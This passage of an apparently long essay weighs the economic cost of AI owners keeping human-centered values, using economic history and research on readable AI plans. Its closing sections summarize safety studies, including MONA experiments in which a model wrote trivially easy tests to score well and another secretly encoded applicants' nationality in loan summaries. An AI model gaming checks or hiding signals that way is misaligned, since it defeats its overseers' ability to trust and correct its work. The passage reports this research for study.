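*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) tested political rights more directly, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. Dictatorships tend to collapse during economic crises, so new democracies start out with depressed economies, which makes democracy look worse for growth than it is. After adjusting for each country's recent GDP and permanent characteristics, the paper found that becoming a democracy raised GDP per person by about 20% over 25 years. A different method, based on the way democracy spreads through a region in waves, gave about 25%. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years, and only a little richer after ten to fifteen.

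They modeled this gain as a one-time increase in the level of GDP, not a lasting rise in its growth rate. If a state's wealth rose by 20% along with its GDP, the gain would offset a values tax of about 2% on returns over the 8.5 e-foldings of growth that the sunlight reaching Earth allows. Over the 31 e-foldings that the Sun's whole output allows, it would offset a tax of only 0.6%.

Even this may be too generous, because the comparison is with ordinary dictatorships. Many dictators give up growth to stay in power, as North Korea's rulers have done for decades, so a growth maximizer would be a much stronger competitor.

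### Forced labor in Peru and Java

From 1573 to 1812, Spain made more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares districts just inside and just outside the area that had to send workers, along a stretch of its boundary where the land, the population and earlier taxes had been much the same. Almost 200 years after the system ended, households inside the area consumed about 25% less, and the rate of stunted growth among their children was about 6 percentage points higher.

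Large landowners dominated the districts outside the boundary, so those districts had not been free and equal. But the landowners had secure property and enough influence to get roads built, and small farmers still use those roads today. Inside the boundary, the Spanish had kept out large estates, which would have competed with the mines for workers. After independence, peasants there had no enforceable title to their land, and others took much of it.

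Forced labor on Java had different results. From the 1830s to the 1870s, the Dutch made Javanese villagers grow sugar cane for 94 factories. *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2018) compares places near these factories with places near hypothetical factory sites, using 1,000 alternative layouts along the same rivers. People within a few kilometers of a real factory site now consume about 10% more than people more than 10 kilometers away. Villages that had to grow cane also have more schools than villages just outside the system.

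Dell and Olken think the difference comes from what the colonizers built. Raw cane is heavy and spoils quickly, so the Dutch needed factories, roads and railways close to the fields. Spain marched men to distant mines and built little in their villages. The Java study compares more and less exploited places within one colony, so it can't show how the island would have developed without the Dutch.

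These studies measure what happened to the places that supplied the labor. The values tax is what the colonizers would have lost by leaving people alone, which was probably a lot. At its peak, money from Java made up more than a third of the Dutch government's revenue. Honest trade would have replaced some of that money, but surely not all.

### Growth without rights

The Soviet Union industrialized quickly by taking grain and labor from its peasants, millions of whom starved in 1932 and 1933. Its economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1950s but only about 2% a year by the early 1980s, by Western estimates. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, under one-party rule.

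But China's boom began when farmers gained the right to keep what they produced beyond a quota. Acemoglu and Robinson note that peasants abandoned collective farming on their own before the government made the change official. China's boom is therefore strong evidence that economic rights help growth, but not that political rights do.

A poor country can also grow by copying, which takes discipline and investment but less freedom to experiment than inventing does. In 1976 a Samsung engineer took apart an American microwave oven to see how it worked. His first two copies melted, but by 1987 Samsung had a fifth of the world market. South Korea held its first free presidential election in decades at the end of that year.

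A country at the technological frontier has nobody to copy, so it has to invent, and its government can't tell in advance who will have the useful ideas. The inventors behind America's growth in the 19th century, for example, came from very varied backgrounds. The same argument is the usual explanation for the Soviet slowdown, and it implies that rights should matter more as a country gets richer. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy raised income by similar amounts in poorer and richer countries, though few of the countries that democratized were at the frontier. China has reached the frontier in batteries and electric cars without becoming democratic.

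Two owners with equally good AI would start at the same frontier. An owner whose respect for rights led to more inventions would gain a lead, but the growth maximizer could copy those inventions, as Samsung did, without granting any rights itself.

### Taking land and people

The settler colonies with the best institutions for Europeans were also built on land taken from others. In 1877 the United States seized the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the land's value when it was taken, plus 5% simple interest, or about $105 million altogether. If the government had invested $17.1 million in 1877 and reinvested a 5% return every year, it would have had about $2.6 billion by 1980. It could have paid the award and kept 96% of the money. (The Sioux refused the payment and still want the land.)

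Historians disagree about how much slavery contributed to economic growth. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that its profits helped finance British industry. Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth estimated that slavery wealth raised Britain's national income by about 3.5% by the 1830s, and the income of capitalists by 11%. For the United States, Edward Baptist attributed almost half of all economic activity in 1836 to cotton, directly or indirectly. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode replied that he had counted the same value several times, and that cotton made up only about 5% of output.

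There is much less doubt that slavery enriched slaveholders. In 1860 enslaved Americans had a higher market value than all the country's railroads and factories. But the South as a whole had fewer cities, schools and factories than the North. Slaveholders could take the people they enslaved with them when they moved, so they had less reason to improve the places where they lived. As with Slim's monopoly, respecting rights would have benefited most people but cost the owners a lot of money.

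### When owners no longer need people

Slaveholders and colonial governments at least needed their victims alive and able to work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of need is much of the reason societies have stayed tolerable for humans. People influence governments and markets openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because these systems depend on them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers, who in turn become customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

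Many rights grew out of this dependence. States that needed skilled workers paid for schools, and states that needed large armies extended political rights to the men who served in them. Soldiers could also refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think that even under dictatorships such as those that ruled South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later.

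AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens even if it never disobeyed anyone. A government that taxes AI companies doesn't need its citizens to earn much, and one with automated police and weapons doesn't need their consent. Such governments would lose less by taking away civil liberties. The closest existing cases are states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

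Paying everyone an income from AI profits would keep people fed but might not restore their influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them. This is more worrying if Acemoglu and Robinson are right that elites share power only under pressure. If that pressure comes mostly from people's ability to refuse to work, pay taxes or fight, automation takes away the means by which people won their rights.

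This could happen gradually. While a few essential jobs still need humans, the people who do them can bargain, though perhaps only for themselves. For example, an electrician can bargain when nobody else can repair the power supply.

### Which benefits would remain

Rights currently help growth in several ways, and automation would affect them differently.

| How rights help growth now | When AI does the work | Whom this still protects |
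|---|---|---|
| Owners build more when nobody can seize the result | Still helps | Owners of land, machines and shares |
| Enforceable contracts let strangers trade and lend | Still helps | Anyone with something to trade |
| New firms can challenge old ones | Still helps, but starting a firm takes capital rather than talent | Investors |
| Schooling and health care make workers more productive | Stops helping | Nobody |
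| People from any background can invent | Mostly stops helping | Nobody |
| Elections and a free press expose bad decisions | Unclear, since AI might find the mistakes instead | Perhaps voters |

Acemoglu and colleagues found signs that democracy raises income through schooling, health care, investment, economic reform and less social unrest, but they couldn't say how much each contributes. If half of the 20% gain came from better-educated and healthier workers, the remaining gain of about 10% would be enough to cancel a values tax of 0.3% over 31 e-foldings.

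The remaining benefits also wouldn't favor a human-centered owner very much. A growth maximizer would honor contracts with other powerful owners because it wants to keep trading with them. The human-centered owner might borrow more cheaply if lenders trusted it more, but neither owner would gain anything by protecting people who have no wealth and no useful work.

An owner who respected those people would then give up resources, mainly land, and get nothing in return. Towns, cities and roads cover only about 1% of the world's habitable land. As with land left wild, the owner's output would eventually fall in proportion to the land it gave up, so leaving people their homes would cause a one-time drop in output of about 1%. Farms cover almost half of habitable land, so letting everyone keep farming as they do now would reduce output far more, unless the owner could persuade farmers to sell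 or could grow food in much less space.

A growth maximizer would want all of that land. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024* (2024), which explains the Nobel prize for Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, colonizers exploited local people where there were many to put to work, and Europeans settled in larger numbers where fewer people lived. These settlers wanted the land more than the labor, and they often drove out the people living there. An economy that doesn't need human workers would resemble the settler colonies more than the silver mines of Peru.

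Courts can apparently protect some people's property for centuries while denying others any, so owners may be able to weaken poor people's property rights without endangering their own. The settlers had secure titles to land that others had recently lost. In 1619 Virginia set up an elected assembly that was broad for its time, yet women couldn't vote, and neither could the enslaved people whom the colony later held in large numbers. Someone who owned shares in AI companies before human work lost its value would have a better chance of being among the people whom courts protect.

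## How much do trust and legitimacy earn back?

Human-centered values can also earn an AI owner money. Business partners spend less on guarding against an owner they trust, lenders offer it more credit, and people obey it more readily if they think it has a right to govern. Whether these gains offset the losses from holding these values depends on how much the owner still needs other people and how well a growth maximizer can pass for trustworthy.

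### Dealing with a trusted partner

Suppose a supplier ships goods worth 100 before the buyer pays. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the buyer will never pay, it has to charge about 105 to break even, or spend money on lawyers and insurance. A buyer known for paying its bills avoids most of this extra cost. In 2003 Jeffrey Dyer and Wujin Chu published a study of 344 relationships between carmakers and suppliers in the United States, Japan and South Korea. Transaction costs, such as the cost of haggling and drawing up contracts, were about five times as high for the carmaker that suppliers trusted least as for the one they trusted most.

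Sellers benefit from trust too. In an experiment by Paul Resnick and colleagues, an established eBay dealer sold matching postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more for the postcards sold under his usual name.

Economists have also looked for benefits to whole countries. Knack and Keefer (1997), in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, compared 29 market economies using surveys that asked whether most people can be trusted. In countries where the share saying yes was 10 percentage points higher, income per person grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster. That would be a large effect in a rich country growing by 2% a year. But people in richer, more equal and better-educated countries also trusted one another more, so trust may not have caused the growth.

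Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, tried to separate cause from effect by studying Americans whose ancestors came from 24 places. Children partly inherit their parents' trust in strangers, so if the descendants of early Italian immigrants are more trusting than those of later ones, trust in Italy has probably fallen. Algan and Cahuc compared such changes with changes in income between 1935 and 2000. They estimated that with Sweden's level of inherited trust, income per person in 2000 would have been 6% higher in Britain, 11% higher in France, 17% higher in Italy, 69% higher in Russia and 546% higher in Africa, which they had to treat as a single place.

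If wealth rose in step with income, Britain's gain would offset a values tax of 0.7% over the 8.5 e-foldings of growth that Earth's sunlight allows, and Italy's would offset 1.8%. Even these small figures are doubtful. In *A Comment on “Inherited Trust and Growth”*, Müller, Torgler and Uslaner (2012) pointed out that the trust estimates for 1935 come from very small samples. In *A replication of “Inherited Trust and Growth”*, Eder (2018) found that the original analysis used different time lags for trust and initial income, and that the effect of trust was no longer significant with consistent lags.

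The wider literature has a similar problem. *Social Capital and Economic Growth* (Xue, Reed and van Aert, 2024) pooled 957 estimates from 83 studies of trust, membership in associations and related measures. Journals tend to publish striking results, and correcting for this cut the average effect on growth by at least half. In the paper's preferred estimates, the average was very small and statistically insignificant, although the true effect seemed to vary widely between cases.

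The country studies are a poor guide to the values tax, because trust between strangers makes business cheaper for everyone in the country, including any growth maximizer who lives there. The carmakers and the eBay dealer are closer to the case of one owner competing with another.

### Lending to a king who can't default at will

In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan and demanded that the lenders renew it. They didn't get their money back until 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that the Crown had trouble borrowing because nobody could stop it from breaking the terms of its loans.

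The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary and gave Parliament much more control. The king now needed its consent to raise or change taxes, and he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament represented wealthy people, including many who might lend to the government, so it had good reason to make sure the government repaid them. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, about 40% of national income, and this borrowing helped England fight France. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s.

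Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Glorious Revolution, partly because of wars, and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also paid no less to borrow than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reforms like Britain's in the short run.

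Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that interest rates are the wrong measure. Charging an unreliable king higher interest makes default more tempting, so lenders mostly protect themselves by lending him less. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693 and had £29.6 million by 1715. War explains some of the borrowing, but Parliament authorized loans worth 46% of the Crown's yearly income in 1699 and 1700, when England was at peace, compared with about 5% under the previous two kings. I think Cox has the stronger argument if the claim is about how much a government can borrow rather than the interest rate it pays.

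For an AI owner, access to credit could be worth more than a good price. Suppose two owners each have 100, earn 10% a year on whatever they invest and pay 5% on loans. If lenders trust one with another 100 and the other with only 20, the first makes 15 a year and the second makes 11. The difference shrinks if lenders have equally good investments of their own, because they will then want nearly 10%. It also shrinks as the owners get richer. An owner with ten times the combined wealth of its possible lenders can't increase its capital by more than a tenth by borrowing, however much they trust it.

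### Do people obey a legitimate authority more readily?

Here, an authority is legitimate if people feel they ought to obey it even when they could get away with disobeying. A legitimate government can spend less on police and tax inspectors.

English taxes rose along with English debt after 1688. According to Cox, they averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, then reached twice that by 1695 and three times that by 1700. Parliament was willing to grant more because it now granted taxes for short periods and could stop renewing them. Adjusted for how long it would have to wait, it could cut off about 69% of William and Mary's income, compared with 7% of James II's. The increase shows how much the Crown gained from the consent of a few hundred powerful men, but it isn't evidence that ordinary taxpayers paid more willingly.

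Evidence on whether legitimacy leads ordinary people to obey the law is mixed. In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed people in Chicago and found that those who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and that legitimacy mattered more than the perceived risk of getting caught. But people may not report their own offenses accurately. When Minnesota's tax office sent taxpayers letters appealing to their conscience in the 1990s, the letters had almost no effect on what people declared. In Denmark, random audits by Henrik Kleven and colleagues found hardly any cheating on income that employers and banks report to the government, but a lot on income that people report themselves.

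Monitoring therefore seems to achieve much of what legitimacy might otherwise achieve. AI should make monitoring cheaper, and a growth maximizer would have no qualms about monitoring everyone.

### Do customers pay more for AI they trust?

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than OpenAI's ChatGPT, and 66% trusted it more than Google's Gemini. Yet only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, while 58% had ChatGPT. People who used Claude also trusted it more, with 76% putting it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it.

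Zou also asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. But they spent no real money, and only 18% of the users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. In a survey of 4,250 online shoppers in four countries, which TechRound reported, more preferred a free AI shopping assistant that advertisers influence (43%) than a paid one that is impartial (27%).

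People seem willing to pay for a guarantee. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), an experiment with 610 people, participants could bid for a label that ruled out any leak of their data. The average bid was close to what avoiding a leak was worth to them in money, with little or nothing added for the seller's good character. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 Americans about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them, and found that trust predicted whether people would pay for the agent but not how much.

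Actual spending is harder to interpret. In July 2026, Anthropic received 65% of the money that developers spent through Vercel, a service that connects software to competing AI models, but handled only 30% of the text, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Its customers therefore paid more than four times as much per unit of text as other companies' customers. Some of that difference may reflect trust, but developers also pay more for a model that writes better code, and these figures can't separate the two.

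A company's position on AI safety may even lose it money if it angers governments. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company also expects that government hostility could reduce its revenue (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so these warnings show that a penalty is possible but don't show how large it would be.

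### When does trust cover the tax?

Suppose a human-centered owner competes with a rival that nobody trusts. Let s be the share of the rival's income that comes from dealing with others, p the extra fraction that a trusted owner earns on the same dealings, and τ the values tax. The human-centered owner grows faster if

p × s > τ

If p is the 8% from the eBay experiment and the values tax is 3%, an owner who gets 60% of their income from others earns 4.8% from trust and comes out ahead. The owner breaks even when that share is 37.5%. The last column gives the wealth ratio after 8.5 e-foldings if the two owners start with equal wealth.

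| Share of income from others | Income gained through trust | Gain or loss after the values tax | Wealth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8% | +1.8% | 1.17 |
| 37.5% | 3.0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.6% | −1.4% | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.4% | −2.6% | 0.80 |

The 8% is only an illustration. A firm with a 20% profit margin would earn 40% more profit if it could charge 8% more at the same cost. Honesty might also cost such a firm a larger share of its profit.

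The share of an owner's income that comes from dealing with others will probably fall. Today even the richest firm buys chips, hires people and sells to strangers. An owner whose AI can mine, build, repair and invent needs less from anyone else, and its obedient systems can work together without trust. Size also reduces dependence on trade. Exports are about 11% of output in the United States but about 80% in Belgium, because a large economy can make more of what it needs at home.

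If the share starts at 60% and halves with every two e-foldings, the human-centered owner first gets about 1% ahead of its rival. The lead is gone by the time the rival has grown 20-fold, and after 8.5 e-foldings the owner is 12% behind. However long growth continues, the income from trust never adds up to more than a one-time gain of about 15%, while the tax it has to cover keeps lowering the owner's growth rate.

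Human-centered owners could slow this down by trading mostly with each other. If they start with most of the world's wealth, they have many partners, and they could refuse to deal with anyone they don't trust.

### What if the growth maximizer behaves well too?

A growth maximizer will also be honest as long as honesty is profitable, and a patient one will lie only when the lie is worth more than its reputation. Until then p is zero, because both owners earn the same premium. The maximizer also saves money by doing things its partners can't see or don't mind, such as clearing a forest.

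Suppose a maximizer's reputation brings in an extra 5 a year, and it could earn 10% on other investments. Its reputation is then worth 50, so it will keep a promise if breaking it would gain 40, but break it if the gain is 60. If automation reduces the extra income to 1 a year, the reputation is worth only 10, and many more betrayals become profitable. Partners might therefore have decades of good experience with a maximizer and then lose everything when it stops needing them.

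Impulsive people struggle to fake commitment over many dealings, because small temptations come up constantly and someone eventually notices a lapse. A patient rival with excellent AI can fake it more easily, because the AI can keep track of exactly who is watching. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed that a purely selfish player in a long game may cooperate until shortly before the end, provided the other player thinks there is some small chance that it is sincere. Similarly, Charles II borrowed more than a million pounds before he stopped paying his lenders in 1672.

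A more promising reply is that AI could make intentions easier to check. An owner might let its partners inspect the instructions its AI follows and test copies of the AI in thousands of invented situations, including ones where betrayal would benefit the owner. The partners would also need to know that the owner can't later change the instructions or switch to a different AI. If this worked, a human-centered owner could show that it would keep a promise even at a loss, and a maximizer that planned to keep it only for now would fail these checks.

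A growth maximizer could still earn trust by binding itself. It could give its AI an irrevocable instruction to repay a loan, or post collateral that it would lose if it cheated. Its partners would see that it cares nothing for them but would have no reason to mind. North and Weingast make much the same point about England. They write that Parliament's motives were "no more lofty than those of the Crown", but the courts and the king's veto kept it from behaving as the Stuarts had, so lenders didn't have to rely on its goodwill.

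Parliament's reliability also didn't help people who had nothing to lend. In 1698, while it was building its reputation with creditors, it opened the African slave trade to every English merchant who paid a 10% duty. A growth maximizer could likewise be reliable only toward its creditors.

A human-centered owner might keep some advantage where nobody can specify good behavior in advance. A binding promise covers only the situations its writers foresaw. Two firms that plan to develop a new technology together for thirty years can't list everything that might go wrong, so each would be safer with a partner who wants to treat it fairly than with one who looks for gaps in the contract. Better AI should help the firms find more of those gaps before they sign, but it would also help a maximizer find the ones that remain.

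## What does it cost to accept only plans that humans can understand?

An owner that wants people to stay in charge may refuse any plan that people can't understand. If its AI proposes a good merger or factory design but nobody can see why it would work, the owner turns it down, while a growth maximizer with the same AI goes ahead. Human review also takes time, but that is a separate disadvantage. Even if reviewers could read and think instantly, they would still have to reject good plans they couldn't understand.

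### The best of fewer plans

Suppose an AI considers N plans and people can understand a fraction p of them. The growth maximizer carries out the best of all N plans, while the human-centered owner carries out the best of the pN that people can understand. With a million plans and p = 1%, the owner chooses from 10,000. If those 10,000 are otherwise no different from the rest, the best of them will on average rank about 100th out of the million. The owner's loss therefore depends on how much better the best plan is than the 100th best. In every row of the table, the average plan is worth 100.

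| How the values of plans are spread | Best of 1,000,000 | Best of 10,000 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 200 | 200 | 199.98 | 99.99% |
| Normal, with a standard deviation of 10 | 149 | 139 | 93% |
| Pareto, with an exponent of 1.5 | 893,000 | 41,000 | 5% |

If the value of plans follows a normal distribution, the owner loses about one standard deviation, because plans become rare so quickly toward the top that the best few hundred are fairly close in value. If it follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α = 1.5, a plan worth twice as much is only 2.8 times as rare at any point in the range, so the best plan is usually far ahead of the 100th. The owner then keeps a fraction p^(1/α) of the value, where p is the share of plans that humans can understand. For p = 1%, that is 4.6%.

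Delivery routes and suppliers probably resemble the first two rows, because the options all do much the same job. Inventions and start-ups are closer to the last row, since a few of them earn most of the returns. Under the same rule, an owner could therefore lose very little in running its warehouses but nearly all the returns from its research.

The loss compounds if the owner faces this choice repeatedly. Suppose each plan sets the owner's growth rate for one year, and these rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The growth maximizer then grows by about 9.9% a year and the human-centered owner by about 8.9%, a values tax of about 10% on returns. Over the 8.5 e-foldings of growth that Earth's sunlight allows, the human-centered owner's share of all wealth would fall from half to about 30%.

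The owner could make up the whole loss by having its AI consider 100 million plans, so that people can understand a million of them. If planning takes 0.1% of the rival's resources, this would take 10% of the owner's. But the rival could also consider 100 times as many plans. In the normal case it has little reason to, because its best plan would improve by less than one standard deviation. In the Pareto case its best plan would be worth about 22 times as much, so the rival would surely expand its search.

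### Are the best plans the hardest to follow?

So far we have assumed that the plans people can follow are a random sample, but the owner's loss depends on how many of the *best* plans people can follow. Suppose value and difficulty are both normally distributed, and people can follow the easiest 1% of plans. If the correlation between value and difficulty is 0.5, the owner loses about 2.8 standard deviations of value, compared with one for a random sample. If the correlation is −0.5, so that simple plans tend to be better, the owner loses only about 0.1.

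The best plans may or may not be simple enough for humans to understand. Simple plans have fewer parts that can go wrong, but competitors have usually tried the obvious good ones already. Simple plans also have an advantage today because human workers need to understand a plan well enough to carry it out, but AI workers could carry out complicated plans just as easily.

Board games offer some evidence that stronger play is harder for humans to follow. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and experts first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder, then saw that it was brilliant. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined the layers of a chess model that plays at grandmaster level. The early layers represented human ideas such as control of the center with up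 to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the model's strength. The chess result is only weak evidence about plans, because a program can arrive at an ordinary move in a very strange way.

### Understanding a plan and checking it

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they refuse, he said, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

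People who don't understand a plan might still be able to evaluate it rather than approve it blindly. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Issa Rice distinguished "understandable" plans, whose reasons a person can grasp, from merely "evaluable" ones, whose reasons a person can judge by following some procedure with help from AI. In Wei Dai's refinement, someone who understands a plan has the reasons in their own head, even if an AI tutor put them there, while someone who evaluates a plan takes part in a procedure that ends in a score and may never see how the whole thing fits together. Dai guessed that Christiano would accept plans that are only evaluable. Christiano replied that he didn't use the words this way. He was interested in what people would want on reflection, and regarded "humans with AI help" as one hypothesis about how to find that out.

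A comprehensible plan is one whose reasons a human can follow, and a checkable plan is one that humans can test by a reliable procedure without following its reasons. If people can follow 1% of plans but can check 20%, an owner that accepts checkable plans loses about a third of a standard deviation, instead of the whole one it would lose by accepting only comprehensible plans. In the Pareto case, it keeps 34% of the value instead of 5%. Accepting checkable plans also partly answers Dai's objection that people can't steal a strategy too subtle for them to understand, because they can steal it if they have a good enough way to test it.

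### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Mathematics has a very reliable test. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture is about the permanent, a number calculated from any square grid of numbers by adding and multiplying. A similar number, the determinant, has a shortcut that stays manageable as the grid grows. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut.

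Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step against fixed rules of logic. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, that its Lean version runs to about 73,000 lines, and that no mathematician had gone through the proof when it came out. Without waiting for one to do so, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) that Lean certifies the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand, though he described the techniques from "what little I understand so far".

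Computers can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read in practice. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that an AI proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous statement with consequences for the pattern of prime numbers, takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. At one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 20 months to read it.

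People still have to read the statement that the computer checked, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement but not that the statement is the one people care about. In October 2026 both companies' models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any method for solving certain logic problems must be. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced.

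People can also come to understand an AI's result after it has been produced. The mathematician Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. After OpenAI's models proved it, she spent weeks doing almost nothing but trying to understand the proof, then studied it with several colleagues and gave a talk about it, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*. Sanjeev Khanna and two co-authors published a faster way to find the cheapest network that connects a set of points, which is useful for laying cable. They credited AI with the main ideas and described their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. An owner that accepts only comprehensible plans would have had to wait for this work, while one that accepts checkable plans could have used a machine-checked method at once and learned why it works later.

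### Why business plans don't come with a proof

A proof needs a precise claim. "This merger will be good for the company and its workers" is too vague to prove, and a version precise enough for a computer would leave out much of what people meant. A plan's outcome also depends on facts that nobody can derive from axioms, such as how a rival will respond or what voters will think in three years. Often the only real test of a plan is to carry it out. But a government can't fight a war twice to compare strategies, and a ten-year test comes too late for an owner that has to decide today.

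People can often check parts of a plan even if they can't check the whole. Engineers can simulate a bridge, programmers can run tests and a shop can try a new price in one town. An owner might also rely on its AI's record. If 990 of the last 1,000 small investments made money for reasons nobody understood, the next one is probably safe too. But that record is little help in judging a plan to replace the currency, because no earlier plan was like it.

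A human-centered owner can also find out whether a baffling plan works by watching a rival try it. If a growth maximizer carries out the plan and becomes richer, the human-centered owner can copy it, and the loss is then only a fixed delay. Copying doesn't help if the rival keeps its methods secret, or if the plan was to take something that only one owner can have.

### What readable answers cost

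Most experiments on readable AI come from researchers who worry that an AI may not be obedient and want people to be able to catch its mistakes, so they study an alignment tax. Their results are still useful here because an owner who wants to understand a perfectly obedient AI faces much the same restriction.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school math problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose but the solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues then tried a game in which a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The large model sometimes had to write correct solutions that convinced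 the verifier, and sometimes wrong ones that fooled it. After several rounds, the large model was much more accurate than before any of this training, and its correct solutions were as easy for people to judge as they had been then.

The model trained for legibility was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". According to a later summary, the legible model solved 60% of problems instead of 80%, a quarter fewer. The game also stopped working well when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the model it was judging, though better settings might have fixed this. If the same holds for people, legibility training could fail when AI becomes far more capable than they are.

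That summary comes from *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), which also describes a way to avoid most of the loss in accuracy. Kim and Lee trained one model only to be correct and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The first model solved 57.0% of problems on its own, and the pair solved 56.9%. A single model trained in roughly the old way solved 22.3%. An owner may therefore lose little accuracy if one model solves problems by any method and another explains the solutions afterwards, though the owner has to pay for the second model.

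This is encouraging, but schoolchildren can solve the problems Kim and Lee used, so a readable explanation always existed. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They rewarded the second model for reaching the same answer as the first, not for giving the first model's actual reasons. That is enough for an owner who wants to check an answer, but an owner who wants to know why its AI chose a plan could get a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with the choice.

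To see the actual reasons, people would have to read the AI's working. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that this text may be drifting away from readable language. It proposes that developers report, on a scale from 0 to 4, how well a person could follow the reasoning without help, much as *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) had suggested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish some evidence about legibility, but they define it differently. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests instead whether a weaker model can complete a half-finished piece of reasoning.

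These measures of how readable the reasoning is don't include the extra computing power needed to keep it readable. If readable reasoning took twice as much computing power per plan, an owner with a fixed budget could consider only half as many plans, and would lose about 0.14 standard deviations in the normal case and 37% of the value in the Pareto case.

### Approving plans before seeing the results

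*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) restricts what an AI learns to do rather than how it explains itself. An AI usually learns from results, so it may find a long sequence of steps that works for reasons no human could have predicted. Under MONA, an overseer scores each step by how useful it seems for the future, without seeing the results. Training therefore doesn't reward plans whose merits the overseer can't see in advance.

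In one test, a model wrote a piece of software after writing the checks for it. Ordinary training taught it to write very easy checks, so it scored well but produced bad software. The MONA model scored lower but wrote better software. In another test, a model had to decide on loans without considering nationality. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model secretly signaled the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, and scored higher than an honest model could. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

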